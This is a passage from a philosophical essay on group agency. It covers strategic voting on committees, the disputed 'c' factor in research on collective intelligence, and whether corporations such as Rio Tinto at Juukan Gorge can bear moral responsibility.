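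The argument gives groups less independence than the phrase "a mind of its own" suggests. The ethics committee's verdict can be worked out from its members' votes on risk and consent, though not from their votes on permissibility alone. The committee also applies the same moral standard as all three members, that a permissible trial needs a small risk and valid consent, and differs from most of them only in its verdict.

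### Strategic voting

Moen objects that members can see what the procedure will do with their votes. If Ben votes honestly under the premise-based procedure, the committee will approve a trial he thinks is wrong. If he says the risk is not small, although he believes it is, the committee will reject the trial. Cara can get the same result by voting against the consent. If both do this, the committee's official position will be that the risk is not small and the consent is not valid, although most members believe the opposite on both points.

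Moen gives the example of a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them do not want the party to support emissions cuts. They are unsure how the others will vote, so as a precaution they vote against the claim that greenhouse gases cause warming. The party then denies a fact that every member accepts. Someone who treated the party as an agent responding to evidence would not have predicted this, but someone who knew the members' motives could have. Moen concludes that groups often fail the test of prediction that List and Pettit take from Dennett.

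Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, goes further and argues that members' motives determine the outcome whichever procedure the group uses. Suppose Ben and Cara care most about stopping the trial. They misreport their opinions under the premise-based procedure and vote honestly under the conclusion-based one, and the committee rejects the trial either way. Now suppose Ben cares most about the committee finding that the risk is small, and Cara about it finding that the consent is valid. The committee then approves the trial under both procedures. Ben and Cara vote honestly under the premise-based procedure, but under the conclusion-based one they vote for the trial despite thinking it impermissible, because approval commits the committee to both findings. Whoever chooses the questions can also steer the result. Moen adds that we should not ascribe more minds than we need to explain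 what happens, and so treats group agents as fictions, though sometimes useful ones.

List and Pettit had already discussed strategic voting in *Group Agency*, where they argue that a well-designed group makes honesty "incentive compatible", meaning that no member can get a result she prefers by misreporting her opinion. Premise-based voting has this feature if members care mainly about getting the premises right. A group could encourage that concern, for instance by giving esteem to people who argue and vote sincerely. Moen answers that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that a theory of real groups should not depend on unusually virtuous members.

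Moen is right that we cannot assume honest voting, and a group whose members routinely lie to it will be a poor agent. But the claim that motives determine the outcome is hard to test, because Moen infers the motives from the votes. If Ben votes honestly and the trial goes ahead, Moen's account implies that Ben cared more about the finding on risk than about stopping the trial. But he might have thought it wrong to lie on an ethics committee. If we can find a suitable preference behind any vote, no vote could count against the theory. The procedure also remains part of the explanation, since Ben has no reason to lie about the risk unless the committee will derive its verdict from the premises.

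The party's denial is also not so strange in an agent. Moen considers a woman who denies the evidence on global warming because she does not want to consume less, and replies that she, unlike the party, contains no smaller agents who are misreporting what they believe. The two denials do come about differently, but the test Moen borrows from Dennett concerns patterns of behaviour, not their inner causes. An observer who knew that the party did not want to cut emissions might have predicted its denial just as easily as the woman's.

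### How members take part in the group's reasoning

Townsend asks who makes a group consistent. If the group does it, the group must already be an agent. If the members do it, each member has to intend to become part of a larger mind's machinery, and Townsend doubts that anyone can intend this.

The need for consistency, at least, does not presuppose a group agent. Townsend imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether it should show Olympic diving in place of *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Most want the diving, but most also want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and most want to keep *Mad Men*. This is a problem for the station, but the viewers have nothing to resolve, because they are not trying to do anything together. The members of a court or committee are trying to do something together, and Townsend accepts that each can have this purpose as an individual. The doubt about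 the next step seems exaggerated, because people often agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's ruling or the result of a vote. Before he knows how anyone will vote, Ben can intend that the committee should follow its findings on risk and consent, whatever they turn out to be.

But this reply leads to an objection from Roth. Suppose Ben has to sign the letter approving the trial. If he signs because he wants the committee to stick to its procedure, his action makes sense, but his own intention explains it, and we have less reason to add a group mind. If he has no such intention, the group's judgement still differs from its members' as much as Pettit needs, but Ben is acting against his own judgement for no reason of his own. Roth's point weakens the inference to a group mind but does not entirely remove the difference between the group's judgement and its members'. Ben's intention to follow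 the procedure explains why he signs, but it would also have led him to sign a rejection if the votes on the premises had gone the other way, so it does not make the approval his own moral judgement.

Roth also asks whether a group can intend anything on Pettit's account. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday does not normally reconsider on Saturday morning, unless she has broken her leg or something else has changed. Her intention has settled the matter. Pettit holds that each member remains free to choose whether to act for the group. But if Ben can still choose whether to sign, the committee has not settled the matter. Roth suggests that members must treat the group's decision as settled and act on it directly, as they would on their own earlier decisions. The group would then need some authority over what its members do. Roth does not try to establish that authority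 and remains unconvinced that groups have minds.

### Group agency without full rationality

Flanagan accepts the results about voting but draws a different conclusion from them than List and Pettit do. Given how people ascribe intentions to groups, a group's intentions cannot all be fully rational and also follow from its members' attitudes by a rule. List and Pettit hold that the group's intentions are rational, and infer that its attitudes are not always a function of its members' attitudes. Flanagan concludes instead that the intentions do follow from the members' attitudes by a rule, and that some are therefore not fully rational.

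Flanagan argues that we can identify a group's intention only if it follows from the members' attitudes by a rule. We can learn a prime minister's intentions from what she says, without knowing anything about her neurons, and so can her spokesman. But a committee cannot speak for itself, so its spokesman has to know how the members voted and which rule turns their votes into a decision.

Flanagan's real example is the US Supreme Court's decision in *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949). Five of the nine justices upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia bring certain cases in the federal courts. Three of the five relied on one constitutional argument and two on another, so the law stood even though most of the Court rejected each argument. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in his dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass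 a result". Flanagan concludes that a group's intentions need not fit its beliefs, and that we hold groups only to more basic standards, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

The case is good evidence that people will treat a group as having decided something even when most of its members reject every reason offered for the decision. It also illustrates the problem Pettit warns about, since a lower court looking for a principle to apply in later cases will find none that most of the justices accepted. Flanagan's claim about how we identify intentions is less secure. The public can learn from a company's official announcement that it intends to close a factory, without knowing how the directors voted or what each wanted. This does depend on a rule about who is authorised to speak for the company, but that rule need not derive the company's intention from the attitudes of its members.

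## What does research on collective intelligence measure?

A committee can do its work well or badly whether or not it forms judgements of its own. Psychologists have measured how well small groups perform, and some conclude that a group has an intelligence distinct from that of its members. *Collective Intelligence as Collective Information Processing* points out that researchers apply the term "collective intelligence" to problem-solving teams, flocking animals and the growth of social knowledge, and that it isn't obvious what these have in common. In studies of people, the term usually means either a team's general ability to do many kinds of task or the accuracy gained by combining many people's separate guesses.

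### How researchers obtain the factor *c*

The method for measuring a team's general ability comes from intelligence testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the statistical factor that summarises this tendency general intelligence, or *g*. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups show the same pattern, and named the corresponding factor *c*.

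They studied 699 people in two experiments. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Each group solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made a moral judgement, planned a shopping trip and typed out a text together. The analysis then had three steps:

1. Put each group's five scores on a common scale, so that a good result in typing is comparable with a good result in brainstorming.
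2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tasks. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average across the ten pairs was .28.
3. Find the single number for each group that best accounts for these correlations. The model is *z*ᵢⱼ = λⱼ*c*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ, where *z*ᵢⱼ is group *i*'s score on task *j*, *c*ᵢ is the group's general ability, λⱼ is how strongly the task depends on that ability, and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything peculiar to the group's work on that task.

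The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores and the next for 18 per cent. In tests of individuals, the first factor typically accounts for 30 to 50 per cent. These shares should be compared with a baseline above zero, because each factor would account for 20 per cent even if the five tasks were unrelated. If each pair of *k* tasks has the same correlation *r*, the first factor's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, which is 42 per cent for five tasks with a correlation of .28. The 43 per cent therefore adds little to the finding that the tasks correlate modestly. It does exceed the threshold Woolley and colleagues set for chance, which is equivalent to about 28 per cent. A stricter method, which sets aside variation specific to one task, put the factor's share at 31 per cent.

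The groups then played checkers against a computer. Their *c* scores correlated .52 with their results, so *c* accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation (the square of .52). Members' average intelligence correlated only .18, too little to rule out chance. In the second experiment, with 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in scores across tasks. The final task was an architectural design problem. When 63 people worked on it alone, their intelligence correlated .33 with their results, but members' average intelligence did not reliably predict how well groups did.

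Woolley and colleagues described *c* as "a property of the group itself, not just the individuals in it". Across both experiments, *c* correlated .15 with members' average intelligence and .19 with that of the most intelligent member. It correlated somewhat more strongly with members' ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes (.26) and with the share of women in the group (.23). The correlation with the share of women arose largely because women did better on the eyes test. In the groups that wore recording badges, *c* was lower when a few people did most of the talking (−.41). Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

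### The 2021 meta-analysis

Members of the same research team later pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the test. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, report that the tasks in this analysis had an average correlation of .27, ranging from .12 to .50, and that *c* accounted for 44 per cent of the variation. These figures are almost the same as the 2010 results but come from a much larger sample.

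Riedl and colleagues also found that collaboration process was the strongest predictor of *c*, followed by members' individual skill and then group composition, such as the proportion of women. Process was about twice as important as skill, according to *Collective intelligence can be predicted and quantified, new study finds* (2021), a press release from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley explains that process here means how much effort members make, how sensibly they divide and order the work, and how far the people best at a task do most of it.

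The comparison between process and skill slightly favors process. Researchers can calculate the process measures from the online test platform's records of what each member does during the test, and a group that works hard and gives each job to the right person has already done most of what a good score requires. Members' skill is measured apart from that work. So the result does not mean that a manager would gain twice as much by improving collaboration as by hiring abler people.

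Rowe and colleagues also object that the meta-analysis included only the team's own studies, all of which used the team's own set of tests. About half of these studies had been published. The meta-analysis left out studies by other researchers, most of which had reached different conclusions.

### Does *c* reflect anything more than able members?

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the evidence for *c* was weak. They found that this general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. The first experiment from 2010 illustrates this, since *c* accounted for 74 per cent of the variation on the visual puzzles (a correlation of .86) but only 14 per cent on brainstorming (.38).

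Crede and Howardson also argued that two statistical artefacts may have inflated the correlations. One is low effort, since a group whose members make little effort will score badly on every task. The other comes from nested data: individuals sit within groups, so one able person can raise a group's scores on several tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018) that the data support neither artefact, though they agreed that the measures needed improvement. The dispute about effort is partly about definitions. Woolley's later account makes effort one of the processes that produce collective intelligence, so a group that tries hard at everything does have a high *c*. In an individual, however, we would usually call this diligence rather than intelligence.

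Rowe and colleagues had already reviewed the evidence in 2021. They found that *c* had a correlation of .26 with performance on later tasks, while members' average intelligence had a correlation of only .06, though the second figure came from five samples. They did not conclude that *c* was the better predictor. Three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put the correlation with members' intelligence at about .28, and roughly four in five of the studies of *c* were too small to detect a correlation of that size reliably. Attempts to reproduce *c* had all succeeded when Woolley or her co-authors were involved, but every independent attempt had failed at least partly. Rowe and colleagues therefore advised organisations to keep using tests of individual intelligence.

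Independent results vary widely. Rowe and colleagues report that in experiments by Bates and Gupta, members' average intelligence accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. In their own study of 85 Australian students in 29 groups, two factors, one for reasoning and one for acquired knowledge, fitted the scores better than a single factor. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues tested 105 pairs of students on problems with a single correct answer and found that one factor was enough, but that it depended heavily on the members.

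| Study | Groups | Tasks used to measure the group | Correlation between members' average intelligence and group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues | 192 groups of two to five | Puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgement, planning, typing and others | .15 |
| Rowe and colleagues | 29 groups of two to five | Vocabulary, puzzles, brainstorming, memory for a film | .24 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | 105 pairs | Puzzles, number problems, choosing a product to fit a customer's wishes | .65 |

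Differences in the tasks explain much of this. Blanchard and colleagues measured individual intelligence with half of a set of visual puzzles and gave pairs the other half as one of three group tasks. In the other two tasks, each person answered alone before agreeing on an answer with a partner, so a pair's score was bound to depend on what its members could do alone. Rowe and colleagues found something similar when members' intelligence correlated .69 with their group's score on visual puzzles. Typing a text together or dividing up a shopping trip depends more on coordination and less on reasoning, and is closer to what many teams do at work.

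The evidence on social skill is less damaging to *c* than the critics suggest. Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of .27 between groups' scores and their members' ability to read emotions, practically the same as the .26 found in 2010. It fell short of significance because they had only 29 groups. Blanchard and colleagues used a different test of emotion reading and found that it predicted a pair's score even after they allowed for intelligence and confidence. Neither study found that equal turn-taking helped, however. In Blanchard's study, the pairs whose joint performance most exceeded their members' own ability had less equal conversations than the weakest pairs, perhaps because the better-informed partner took the lead.

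In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies and found three components beneath the general factor: collective memory, attention and reasoning. As an example of collective memory, a group might remember more of a film than any one viewer if each member watches for different things. In this model, tasks correlate most strongly with others that draw on the same component, and *c* summarises what the three components have in common. The model fitted best in established groups, which had had time to develop ways of thinking together. The findings partly support critics who doubted that a single factor was enough, but because they come from the same data, they cannot resolve the complaint that the team has relied on its own tests.

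### Averaging independent guesses

The "wisdom of the crowd" is a different phenomenon, which does not require people to work together or even to meet. Suppose that four people guess the weight of an ox that weighs 550 kilograms. Their guesses are 490, 540, 590 and 620, and the average is 560. Although the typical guess is wrong by about 45 kilograms, the average is wrong by only 10, because some people guessed too low and others too high. For any set of guesses,

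(error of the average)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the guesses.

In this example, the equation is 100 = 2,550 − 2,450. The squared error of the average guess can never be larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses, and for a given level of individual accuracy, it gets smaller as the guesses differ more.

Independence matters because averaging does not cancel out shared mistakes. If everyone has read the same mistaken newspaper report, the average will repeat the mistake. If *n* guesses have no common bias, each has an error variance of σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). This shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but with a correlation of .25 it stays above a quarter of one person's error variance, however large the crowd.

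Pilgrim, Mann and Biro (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, attribute both the wisdom of the crowd and the division of labour to a collective having more information, memory and processing capacity than one person. But the two require very different coordination. Woolley calls an election or a crowd's forecast of a share price "pooled" work, because members contribute separately and a rule combines the results. A hiring decision may be "reciprocal", because members have to respond to and integrate what the others know. The tests of *c* include both kinds of work.

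A group can score very well on an intelligence test when its members' answers are pooled. *Collective intelligence of random small crowds* partly repeats a 2012 experiment by Kosinski and colleagues, who gave people a test of visual puzzles individually. They then randomly sorted the answers into artificial groups, whose members had never talked to each other, and marked each group on its most common answer to each question. The individuals had an average IQ of 122, while groups of twelve scored the equivalent of 145.

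### From group performance to group minds

The artificial groups make it hard to infer from a high score that a group has a mind. Nobody would say that twelve strangers became an agent because a researcher put their answer sheets in the same pile. Similarly, none of the four people guessed the average of 560 kilograms, but that average doesn't become the crowd's belief unless the crowd has a way to adopt it and act on it.

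Real teams talk and coordinate, so *c* could be evidence of something more. But a general factor only describes how groups differ from one another. Computers with fast processors tend to do well on many performance tests, so a factor analysis of their scores would also produce a general factor. That would not show that high-scoring computers have minds or that low-scoring ones lack them. And if all groups did equally well on every task, there would be no *c* to extract, even if every group were an agent.

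The researchers in these experiments supply a new goal with each task, so the wide range of tasks doesn't show that a group meets Pettit's requirement that an agent pursue its goals across different situations. They tell the group to solve the puzzles and then to plan the shopping trip, and the group has no procedure for deciding what to pursue once the instructions end. A trade union with a muddled executive might get a low *c* and still have goals of its own, which a high-scoring team of strangers assembled for an afternoon would lack. If a group already qualifies as an agent on other grounds, *c* may indicate how competent an agent it is.

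*c* also does not measure a group's values, even though one of the original tasks was a moral judgement. Groups' scores on that task ranged from 32 to 81 and correlated with *c* at .42. But the researchers chose the marking scheme, so a high score means that a group did well by the researchers' standard. It does not show whether the group had a standard of its own or judged differently from its members.

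Woolley and colleagues can still be right that *c* belongs to the group and not just to its individual members. Two teams with equally clever members can perform differently because of how the members interact, such as whether one person dominates the conversation. This is consistent with supervenience, and even with Allport's view that only individuals think.

The findings are also hard to extend to nations. The groups in the 2010 experiments had two to five members, who worked on the same task and could respond to one another directly. A country's residents share no such task, and most of them will never speak to each other. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of the field, leaves out the wisdom of crowds because that topic concerns a higher level of analysis than the team. Averaging does work with millions of people, but their errors can only cancel out if the question has a correct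 answer that doesn't depend on their guesses, such as the weight of an ox. The average of a population's opinions on the death penalty describes those opinions, and its accuracy as a moral judgement depends on whether there is a moral truth that people can be independently right or wrong about.

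## Can a group be morally responsible in its own right?

A cat that stalks a bird is an agent, because it has a goal and acts on what it sees. But nobody blames the cat, because it cannot ask whether killing birds is wrong. A moral agent can make moral judgements and act on them, so others can fairly hold it responsible for what it does. An airline that drops unprofitable routes shows only that it can pursue a goal. To be a moral agent, it must also be able to judge that a profitable route is too dangerous for its passengers, and to drop it for that reason.

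In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the American philosopher Peter French argued influentially that companies are moral agents. He used Donald Davidson's test of agency, which says that a person is the agent of an event if some true description presents it as something she did intentionally. If she turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, she is the agent of the alert because she turned on the light intentionally.

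French argued that companies pass this test because they have an internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of posts and the authority each carries, and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. Suppose three directors vote to build a factory. One wants a promotion, one wants to please the chairman and one hopes to live nearby. The company has a different reason, which is that the factory fits its policy of expanding in the region. French inferred that the company builds the factory intentionally, and that it belongs to the moral community as a person does.

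John Danley, a critic of French, replied that companies do not make decisions in the way their organizational charts suggest. Even if they did, French's argument would show only that companies act for reasons of their own, which cats also do without being morally responsible.

### Three conditions for responsibility

List and Pettit's *Group Agency* supplies what French's argument lacks. On their account, we can fairly hold an agent responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

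- It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge the options morally.
- It has the control it needs to choose between them.

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, adds that control requires that the agent could have done something else and that its own beliefs and goals made the difference to what it did. Suppose a ferry sails into a storm because the company's policy puts punctuality before safety. The company's goals made the difference in this case, but they would not have if a drunken captain had sailed against the company's orders.

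### Rio Tinto at Juukan Gorge

On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to expand an iron ore mine. People had occupied the shelters for 46,000 years, and the gorge is sacred to its traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. *Are Corporations Like Psychopaths?* (Schwenkenbecher, 2024) examines the case using the company's documents and the reports of a parliamentary inquiry.

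The choice was morally significant, and the company had alternatives. According to RNZ (2020), Rio Tinto admitted that it had considered four options for blasting, three of which would have spared the shelters, and had not told the traditional owners about the options. The company had legal permission for the blast, but that does not make the blast right.

It is less clear whether the company could judge its options. It obtained the permission before it commissioned the survey that revealed, in 2014, how important the shelters were. Its heritage unit knew the results, but the company said its senior executives did not. Still, List requires only reasonable access to the relevant information, and a company has reasonable access to a report it commissioned. Rio Tinto also had standards by which to judge, since its board review concluded that it had fallen short of internal standards that go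 beyond the law.

The company also had control, since no outsider forced it to go ahead. When the traditional owners learned of the blast and asked for a delay, the heritage unit asked colleagues to stop loading explosives, but the colleagues then loaded more holes.

Schwenkenbecher considers whether Rio Tinto's poor internal communication reduces its responsibility, as a psychopath's disorder might. She argues that it does not, because psychopaths are not at fault for their condition, whereas the company could have fixed its communication. We similarly hold drunk drivers responsible for a crash, even though they could not react properly at that moment, because they could have stayed sober. The comparison works only if the company had earlier chances to notice the problem, and Rio Tinto admitted that it had missed several opportunities to reconsider the mine plan after the survey.

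### Responsibility gaps

Rio Tinto's board found "no single root cause or error" behind the destruction of the Juukan Gorge shelters, only a long series of decisions and omissions. That finding was convenient for the people in charge. The Conversation's *Juukan Gorge inquiry puts Rio Tinto on notice* reports that the parliamentary inquiry thought the board had not fully grappled with the root causes. The inquiry also found it hard to believe the chief executive's claim that he had not known the shelters' significance until the day of the blast. But if the board was right, this may be a case of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a group causes serious harm although no member did enough wrong to answer for it.

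Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but the courts found no individual whose fault matched the scale of the disaster. List uses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. Such a gap occurs when something that can act, but that we do not treat as responsible, does something for which a normal human being would have been responsible, and nobody else is fully responsible for it.

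It is tempting to argue that groups must be responsible because there would otherwise be gaps. List rejects this argument. If an unforeseeable movement of pedestrians causes a stampede, and neither they nor the police did anything wrong, nobody is responsible, however much we might like someone to be. A sound argument has to begin with the group:

1. The harm resulted from the group's own choice.
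2. The group met the conditions for responsibility when it made that choice.
3. An agent that meets those conditions and does wrong is responsible for it.
4. So the group is responsible, whether or not any of its members is.

This version of the argument uses the gap only to explain why the conclusion matters, not as a premise. It therefore avoids an objection that Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) make to Pettit and List in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* They say that talk of a "shortfall" is confused, because a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that we must assign to someone. They also argue that a company may have every capacity for responsibility without having committed the particular act in question. This second point is a fair demand for evidence, and the storm example suggests checking whether the company's policies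 made the difference.

We might instead divide the group's responsibility among its members. Suppose a board of five votes unanimously to dump waste in a river. The motion would have passed without any one director's vote, so if directors are responsible only when their own vote changed the outcome, none of them is responsible. A better test is whether a vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough to pass the motion. The motion needed three votes, so each vote was necessary to any set of three that included it, and all five directors share responsibility.

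But this test does not help when nobody voted for the outcome. In Pettit's worker-owned company, the premise-based procedure committed the group to a sacrifice that all three members opposed. The members are answerable for their votes on the premises and for accepting the procedure, but each may have acted reasonably in both. List concludes that no general scheme can always distribute a group's responsibility to its members.

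### Do individuals escape blame?

Velasquez worries that if we punish the company, the people who carried out its wrongdoing may never face justice. Investors raised a similar complaint about Juukan Gorge. When the board review appeared, ACSI, which represents Australian pension funds, said the only penalty for executives seemed to be lost pay and asked whether £4 million was the right price for destroying cultural heritage. The chief executive and several senior colleagues later left their posts.

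In principle, blaming a company need not excuse the people in it. Responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so a bank robber is no less guilty when the police catch an accomplice. List holds that individuals remain responsible if they knowingly and voluntarily carried out the group's decision, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it. In practice, prosecutors with limited time may accept a fine from the company and not pursue the individuals.

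Pettit has the opposite worry, that if companies are never responsible, people will set them up to do harm without blame. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that anyone who does this is responsible for doing it. Their reply covers deliberate abuse, but not carelessness that builds up over years without anyone planning it.

Punishing a company also hurts innocent people, such as its cleaners and small shareholders. This does not imply that they are guilty, just as imprisoning a mother does not imply that her children are. But the harm to them still needs a justification, as does the harm to citizens who bear the burden of their state's wrongs. Separating compensation from blame can reduce this problem. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that we should not make people liable merely so that someone is responsible, and proposes no-fault insurance for patients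 harmed by medical AI. Such insurance could also compensate a company's victims, although they would not learn from it who had wronged them.

### Guilt without feelings

Amy Sepinwall argues that companies cannot be morally responsible because they cannot feel guilt, and when we blame someone, we want her to feel the wrong she has done. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, finds it paradoxical that companies can perform blameworthy actions but lack the capacities that angry blame requires. He resolves the paradox by arguing that there is more than one kind of responsibility, so companies could have one kind and lack another.

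In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) ask what guilt does for a moral agent and whether something else could serve the same functions. Guilt keeps a wrongdoer's attention on what she did and moves her to apologise, compensate the victim and change her ways even if nobody threatens to punish her.

Björnsson and Hess imagine a chemical manufacturer, Acme, whose competitor accuses it of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. The company reprimands the managers who designed the production line, begins the expensive work of cleaning the river and becomes more careful about environmental risks. It does so because it is committed to repairing any harm it causes. All this could happen even if no employee felt guilty or believed the accusation. Björnsson and Hess call the company's state the moral equivalent of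 guilt.

Björnsson and Hess give two answers to the objection that guilt has to hurt. The better one is that an agent that recognises its wrongs and is moved to put them right is already a suitable target of indignation, whether or not it suffers. The other is that a company that changes its values will come into conflict with its old habits, a disruption it is motivated to avoid. This is a weak substitute for pain, since a new computer system can be just as disruptive.

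From outside, however, Acme's behaviour looks the same as a public relations campaign. *Corporate Sincerity* proposes that a company's moral statement or action is sincere if the values it is meant to express actually guide it. We could test this by checking whether Acme also cleans up pollution that no competitor has noticed.

Schwenkenbecher offers a simpler reply to the objection: the members' feelings may be enough. In 2015 the University of Western Australia planned a research centre under the economist Björn Lomborg. The vice-chancellor withdrew the offer because of staff anger, which was stronger than expected. On this view, members' emotions can alert a group to moral considerations it would otherwise miss. But LeBar (2019) points out that, on Björnsson and Hess's own view, the collective itself must have the capacities of a moral agent, not just its members. The two replies can be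 combined, because the members have the feelings but the channels through which those feelings affect decisions belong to the group. The academics' anger changed the university's decision because it reached someone with the authority to act on it, while the concern of Rio Tinto's heritage staff did not stop the blast.

### Does responsibility require consciousness?

A related objection is that only a conscious being can be a moral agent. Björnsson and Hess argue that a group's responsibility does not depend on whether it feels anything. Consciousness may help people combine information from many sources and use it to control their actions, but a company can do this by circulating reports among its departments and its board. Björnsson and Hess do not think moral agency also requires the felt quality of experience.

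Hess developed a Kantian version of this reply in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018). For Immanuel Kant, morality means acting on principles that everyone could adopt and treating people as ends in themselves, never merely as means. Hess sets three increasingly demanding tests. A moral agent must be able to act on such principles, to give them to itself, and to act out of respect for them. She argues that companies can pass all three without being conscious. For example, a lender acts on a moral principle that it gave itself if it adopts a rule against deceiving customers because deception uses them merely as means, and then keeps to the rule when a lie would be profitable.

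Those who think moral understanding begins with sympathy will not accept this. They may say that an agent that has never felt pain cannot really grasp why causing it is wrong. But a company can use its members' understanding of pain, so the disagreement is again about whether the group as a whole must have the capacity.

### Who sets the group's goals?

Pekka Mäkelä argues that groups are "too much at the mercy of their constitutive individual members" to be responsible in their own right. In 2019 Raul Hakli and Mäkelä extended this argument to robots. If a neuroscientist secretly rewired a woman's brain so that she wanted to steal, we would not hold her responsible, even though she acted on her own desires. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots and groups are in a similar position, because other agents gave them their goals. Bhargava and Velasquez add that when members are to blame for a company's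 wrongdoing, the company has an excuse, because it could not refuse to do what they made it do.

Björnsson and Hess reply that a person's choices also depend on events in her brain, and that this does not remove her control as long as her own commitments largely shape those events. Likewise, Acme's directors are supposed to reason from Acme's commitments rather than their private preferences. They might vote to relax its environmental policy because profit is more central to the company, even though each of them cares deeply about the environment. The company's goals would then be shaping the members' behaviour, which is the reverse of the neuroscientist example.

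The origin of a group's goals does not seem to settle whether it is responsible either. Children get their first values from parents and teachers, but we hold them responsible as adults because they can by then examine and change those values. A company that can revise its strategy has a similar ability, while a shell company that does whatever its owner says does not. The comparison with the brain is limited, however, because directors, unlike neurons, have aims of their own and may vote strategically to serve them. The more a group's members bend its decisions to private ends, the stronger the case for excusing the group and blaming the members.

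List's comparison with AI systems helps clarify what kind of independence matters, because people make up a group but only design and operate an AI system. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a loan-approval program that continues to discriminate after its racist programmer has a change of heart. They think a group, by contrast, would change along with its members. Real organisations are often somewhere in between. They cannot act without people, but a bank's lending rules can go on disadvantaging the same applicants long after the people who wrote them have retired. List's conditions do not mention biology, so an AI system could in principle meet them too, but it would have to be able to judge its goals morally and not merely pursue them.

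### What a group's moral reasoning consists in

A group reasons morally by following procedures for raising moral questions, recording the reasons for its decisions and revising its policies in response. Many organisations have ethics committees and compliance departments for this purpose. Rio Tinto's failures show why each function matters. Heritage staff had no clear way to raise concerns with executives in London. As managers came and went, those in charge of the mine lost track of where the shelters were and why they mattered. The company's operating procedures were too inflexible for it to respond to the survey. Mining News Pro (2020) reported that Rio Tinto would create a new social performance department and give heritage the same priority as safety.

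A group must also be able to answer to outsiders for its judgements. On Pettit's account, a company cannot excuse itself by saying that it misread its own mind. Townsend, in *Groups with minds of their own making*, explains that Pettit also distinguishes statements of belief from promises. If a spokesperson announces that the company believes a site deserves protection, the company can later say that it has changed its mind. If she promises that the company will protect the site, it gives up that excuse too. Others can then challenge the company with reasons and expect reasons in return.

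If responsibility requires such procedures, a company might avoid it by having none. List therefore proposes that regulators license powerful organisations in high-stakes fields only if those organisations can show they meet the conditions for responsibility. List and Pettit also suggest holding some groups responsible before they fully qualify, to encourage them to develop the capacities they lack. Parents do much the same when they hold a teenager responsible for something she is only beginning to manage.

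Such procedures can give a group its own moral standard as well as its own verdicts. Ana, Ben and Cara's ethics committee reached its own verdict but had no standard of its own, because all three members accepted the rule behind the verdict. Acme's commitment to putting right the harm it causes could guide its decisions even if its present directors would not have chosen that commitment. Someone must once have introduced it, though, and members must still be willing to apply it. An organised group can therefore have a moral logic, meaning judgements it reaches through its own procedures. Whether a particular company has one depends on whether its stated principles ever change what it does.

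## Could a group be conscious or have interests of its own?

Philosophers call a being that others can wrong a moral patient. A dog is a moral patient because people can wrong it by hurting it, even though it is not responsible for what it does. We can blame a company for polluting a river, but perhaps nothing we do to the company is bad for it, so it may be responsible without being a moral patient. If people can harm a nation in its own right, the nation has a claim to have its values honoured, separate from its members' claims. If they cannot, any case for honouring those values has to depend on how they matter to the members' lives.

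Many philosophers think that whether a group has interests of its own depends on whether it is conscious. A being is conscious in the relevant sense if there is something it is like to be that being, as there presumably is for a bat but not for a chair. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, separates this kind of experience from awareness, which is access to information that guides what one does. The dispute is about experience, since groups can certainly have awareness. The FBI can be aware of a suspect's movements, and a university closed for the holidays "wakes up" if the press uncovers a scandal.

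### The nation of China

The best-known thought experiment on the subject began as an objection to functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing and worry. Anything in a state with those causes and effects is in pain, whatever its parts are made of.

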